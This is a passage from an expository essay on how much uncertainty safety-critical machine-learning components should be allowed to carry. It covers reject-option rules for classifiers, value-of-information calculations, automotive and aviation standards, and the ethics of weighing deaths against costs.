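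Testing can reveal dependence, but it can't establish independence at very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two components both complete the same 95,000 trials without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that they fail together less than about once in 32,000 cases, which is the same limit as for one component alone. Testing the pair against a target of one failure in a billion cases would therefore take as many trials as testing a single component. The alternative is an argument that doesn't rely on counting joint failures, such as Littlewood and Rushby's case for a second channel so simple that it probably has no faults.

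## When is reducing uncertainty worth the cost?

A redundant component may not be worth adding even if it seldom fails together with the first one. Engineers can nearly always reduce uncertainty further, but each step takes resources, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty may remain.

### What reduction costs

Reducing uncertainty can take more computing time. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, compares designs that withhold an output when it is probably wrong. Checking the classifier's own confidence takes almost no extra computing. Calling backup classifiers one after another until one is confident can take much more. With three backups, the system may run four classifiers in sequence. If each takes 30 milliseconds, the answer can arrive 90 milliseconds later than from a single classifier. A car at 70 km/h travels 1.75 metres in that time.

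Running the classifiers in parallel avoids most of the delay but needs more hardware. Some systems have no room for extra hardware, and one architect in Serban and Visser's survey ruled out n-versioning for that reason.

Every added part also makes the system more complex. Engineers have to design, test and maintain the part, and it can fail. Zoppi and colleagues warn that a finely tuned monitor may work poorly when the system's behaviour changes even slightly. For instance, a timer that flags unusually slow answers needs new settings whenever the hardware changes.

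A cautious system may stop or refuse to answer too often, and users notice this lost availability more than any other drawback of reducing uncertainty. How much it matters depends on the application. A train can stop, and railway systems already treat a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty. An aircraft in flight needs another way to continue because it can't stop. Designers may also weaken a protection to avoid losing availability, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's response by a second to avoid braking for false alarms.

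### When to withhold an output

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. Let e(x) be the probability that the output for input x is wrong. Let C_error be the cost of acting on a wrong output, and C_reject the cost of withholding an output and doing something else instead. A correct output costs nothing. Using the output then has an expected cost of e(x) · C_error, and withholding it costs C_reject. Withholding is cheaper when

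e(x) · C_error > C_reject, or e(x) > C_reject / C_error.

Choosing the lower-cost action for each input also gives the lowest average cost, because the choice for one input doesn't affect the others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its usual form, where an error costs 1 and rejecting an input x costs c(x), which may vary between inputs. The classifier rejects the input when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than 1 − c(x).

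Suppose a hospital must decide when a doctor should check a model's reading of a scan. A check costs €20 and a wrong reading costs €2,000 on average, so under Chow's rule the doctor checks any scan whose error probability is above 20/2,000, or 1 per cent. Of 1,000 scans, 900 have an error probability of 0.4 per cent and 100 have one of 3 per cent. Trusting the model on every scan would cost €13,200, and checking every scan would cost €20,000. Checking only the 100 doubtful scans would bring the total to €9,200.

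The system should accept more uncertainty when its fallback is less reliable. If the doctor is wrong with probability q, the expected cost of withholding is C_reject + q · C_error, so the threshold rises to C_reject / C_error + q. A doctor who misreads 0.5 per cent of scans would raise it from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

The system only needs a probability estimate that falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But an estimate on the wrong side can be expensive. If the hospital's 900 seemingly easy scans actually had an error probability of 2 per cent, following the rule would cost €38,000, nearly twice as much as checking every scan. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites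 research in which Chow's rule performed poorly because of such estimation errors.

The rule also assumes that withholding an output does the same harm whatever the right answer is. In SMIRK, withholding a detection means not braking. That does no harm if the road is clear but may kill someone if it isn't, and it is uncertain which is the case, so the designer has to compare the expected losses from braking and from not braking. The rule fits Groß and colleagues' convoy better, because the convoy's fallback is just a longer gap. Their threshold of 1 in 100,000 would follow from Chow's rule if a dangerous underestimate were 100,000 times as bad as the longer gap.

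*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting an ambiguous input from rejecting a novel one. Chow's rule suits ambiguous inputs, but for a novel input the model's probabilities may mean very little. In *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024), a check of the model's confidence rejected at most 4 per cent of the unknown inputs on three tabular datasets, whereas a separate check of the inputs rejected at least 82 per cent.

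### Withheld outputs and wrong ones

Zoppi and colleagues measured how many correct outputs a system loses when it withholds doubtful ones. They trained classifiers to detect attacks on a computer network, errors in software and leaks in a control system, and left some types of these problems out of the training data. The table gives results for one of the classifiers, a random forest. The error columns give shares of all inputs.

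| Task and check | Errors without the check | Errors with it | Outputs withheld | Share of withheld outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, confidence check | 12.3% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 87% |
| Attacks, confidence and input checks | 12.3% | 2.25% | 24.5% | 41% |
| Software errors, confidence and input checks | 6.3% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 29% |
| Leaks, input check | 12.6% | 0.12% | 12.5% | 99% |

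The leak detector withheld almost every wrong output and almost no correct ones. Its input check was a decision tree, which learns from labelled examples, so a result this good is likely only when the check was trained on examples similar to the new leak.

For network attacks, the average in the last column makes the stricter design look better than it is. With both checks, 41 per cent of the withheld outputs were wrong, so by Chow's reasoning the design is worthwhile if an error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a withheld output. But the confidence check alone prevents two thirds of the errors. Adding the input check withholds another 14.7 outputs in every 100, of which only about 1.65, or one in nine, are wrong. The second check is therefore worth adding only if an error is at least nine times as bad as a withheld output.

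Withholding answers can also make a component much less useful. In one test on photographs, the strictest check cut a weak classifier's errors from 41 to 14 per cent of images, but correct answers fell from 59 to 34 per cent. The classifier gave no answer for more than half of the images. This may still be tolerable for recognising traffic signs from a car, because each sign appears in many successive images. Zoppi and colleagues suggest that a sign recogniser can skip doubtful images if it recognises the sign early enough.

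If a system can tolerate only a few withheld outputs, its designers can limit them directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of withheld outputs below a set value. The paper also covers methods that weight the two types of error differently, which a pedestrian detector would need.

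Another way to recover availability is to use a second classifier when the first withholds its output. Bondavalli's results for images suggest that this has limited benefit. One classifier withheld 33 per cent of its outputs and another 28 per cent. Both withheld an output for the same image 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 9 per cent expected if they had done so independently. The second classifier could therefore provide an output in only about three of every ten cases in which the first did not. These figures are averages over three collections of images, so part of the overlap may be because one collection was harder than the others.

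### Paying for information before deciding

Chow's rule applies to single outputs during operation. Developers face a similar choice before release, when they can accept the component as it is, add redundancy, or pay for more tests and then choose. The value of information is the amount by which a test improves the expected result of that choice. de Neufville, in teaching slides from MIT, calculates it as

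value of information = Σ p_k V(D_k) − V(D),

where p_k is the probability of test result k, D_k is the best design after that result, D is the best design without the test, and V is a design's expected value.

Suppose a warehouse owner wants to use a learned component to steer robots that could damage goods but not people. There is a 70 per cent chance that the component's error rate is low and a 30 per cent chance that it is high. A test that always shows correctly which it is costs 40. The costs here and below are in thousands of euros over the system's lifetime.

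| Option | Cost if the error rate is low | Cost if it is high | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 1,000 | 370 |
| Add redundancy | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Test first, then choose | 140 | 340 | 200 |

Without a test, the owner should add redundancy, at an expected cost of 300. With a test, the owner can accept the component if the error rate is low and add redundancy only if it is high, which reduces the average cost to 160 before paying for the test. The information is therefore worth 140, and because the test costs 40, it leaves the owner 100 better off on average.

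Real tests are less reliable. If this one gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the owner would accept a bad component in 3 cases out of 100 and buy unnecessary redundancy in 7. The average cost, excluding the test itself, would rise from 160 to 195, so the information would be worth 105. *Beyond expected values* (2023), which applies the method to environmental decisions, notes that no imperfect measurement can be worth more than perfect information. A developer can calculate the value of perfect information first and reject any test that costs more.

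A test is worth nothing in this sense if no result would change the decision. For example, if redundancy cost only 80, the owner should add it whatever the error rate. The ranking also depends on how well redundancy works. If the redundant components failed together so often that the system cost 600 when the error rate was high, adding redundancy without a test would cost 390 on average, and accepting would be cheaper. Testing can't remove aleatory uncertainty, as *Quantifying the benefit of load uncertainty reduction* (2024) points out. Even an owner who knows the error rate is low still expects to lose 100.

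*Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture* (Letier, Stefan and Barr, 2014) brought this method to software design, using the example of a mobile system for coordinating emergency teams. Architects describe the uncertain effects of each option as probability distributions, simulate the results, shortlist the best designs and calculate what further information would be worth. Busari and Letier later analysed the same system with a new tool. Ten decisions, such as how to locate a phone and which database to use, gave 6,912 possible designs, and the tool shortlisted 15. The expected net benefit of those 15 designs ranged from 15.2 to 16.4, and perfect information about every uncertain quantity would have added only 0.04. By this calculation, the architects had no reason to wait for better estimates.

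However, the benefit scores contain a mistake. In the published parameters, sending data as XML uses more battery, responds more slowly and takes longer to build and learn than sending unformatted data, and it has no advantages. Yet one shortlisted design scores higher with XML (15.24) than without it (15.17). The scores match a calculation that counts battery use as a benefit. The value of information can't reveal such a mistake, because it covers only the quantities that the model treats as uncertain. Similarly, a team that has never thought of people lying on the road will put no value on a test that includes them.

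### What standards and regulators require

Standards for road vehicles leave most of the decision to the developer. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still don't perform well enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in the dark. Its goal, as quoted in Bondavalli's slides, is the "absence of unreasonable risk" from such shortcomings. This goal sets no number, so someone has to decide what rate of harm is unreasonable for each function.

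ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. It has clauses on the role of quantitative targets and on designing thresholds, but leaves each project's developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also leaves hazard analysis, which developers need to derive a target, to the standards for the whole vehicle. An annex in the 2024 draft lists redundancy and uncertainty estimation among the possible measures, but only as guidance, so developers don't have to use either.

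Ten months before ISO published the document, Bondavalli showed a slide, credited to Burton, that listed open questions for it, including "How much do I have to reduce Uncertainty?" The question will come up again, because ISO has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026. Two preliminary follow-up projects are marked as abandoned.

Aviation has more numbers to start from because official limits already specify how often an aircraft function may fail. Pai derived a miss rate for the runway-sign detector from one of these limits. In November 2025 the European regulator EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the new rules to "maintain the current level of safety", which suggests that a learned component should not get a looser limit than the part it replaces. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial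 intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal already allows for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, where developers could gather evidence while mistakes do little harm.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to systems whose decisions nobody can trace. Halldale reports the association's view that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. By that standard, a network could meet its limit on error rate and still be unacceptable.

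The National Academies committee notes that the US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in a system's development, while the road-safety regulator tends to get involved near the end. The committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is "sufficiently safe" before it comes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. It also proposes review boards like those that approve research on human subjects, and an independent body that collects and publishes reports of crashes and near misses. These changes would move the burden of proof to the manufacturer, but they don't specify how safe a system must be.

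### Whether expected cost can justify a risk of death

Chow's rule and the value of information both require a numerical loss for each error. If an error can kill someone, that loss includes a value assigned to a death, and people disagree about whether anyone should make decisions this way.

Suppose a second sensor would add €100 to the cost of each of a million cars and prevent eight deaths in total over the cars' lifetime. That is €12.5 million for each death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at €10 million, the sensor would not be worth adding under an expected-cost calculation.

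A defender of the calculation can reply that the same €100 million might prevent 20 deaths if spent on crash barriers, so insisting on the sensor would mean 12 more deaths. Developers also implicitly put a value on avoiding errors even when they refuse to state one. Suppose a developer has to keep errors below a fixed limit and wants to withhold as few outputs as possible. The best policy is to withhold the outputs most likely to be wrong until the rest meet the limit. If the last output withheld has an error probability of 1 in 1,000, the developer is acting as if an error were 1,000 times as bad as a withheld output. Stating that ratio openly at least allows other people to challenge it.

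The point about barriers holds only if someone builds them. A carmaker that leaves out the sensor will probably keep the money or sell the car for less. Its owners and customers then gain, but some of the people who die are pedestrians who gained nothing and never agreed to the risk. A cost-benefit total doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. In Tempe, Uber benefited from a car that braked less often for false alarms, while Elaine Herzberg was exposed to the danger.

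The calculation is also open to a practical objection, because it needs a probability of death from the developer, who usually has an interest in a low figure. Strict safety targets require such low rates of death that nobody else can easily check the figure by testing.

Opponents of the cost-benefit calculation have to say which risks are small enough, or shared fairly enough, to impose, because if nobody may impose any risk of death on a person who hasn't agreed to it, nobody may drive, with or without a learned component. One answer is to limit the risk to any individual regardless of cost, and to weigh costs only below that limit. British safety regulators treat industrial hazards in roughly this way. Another is to require that a system be at least as safe as a human driver, as Oboril and colleagues did for motorways. This comparison would have to hold for each group of road users, because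 a system could match human drivers on average and still kill more pedestrians and fewer passengers.

Under either answer, expected cost helps to choose between designs that are already within the limit. The harder moral question is where that limit lies. A developer can work out what a sensor costs and how many errors it prevents, but that knowledge doesn't give the developer any special authority to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear.
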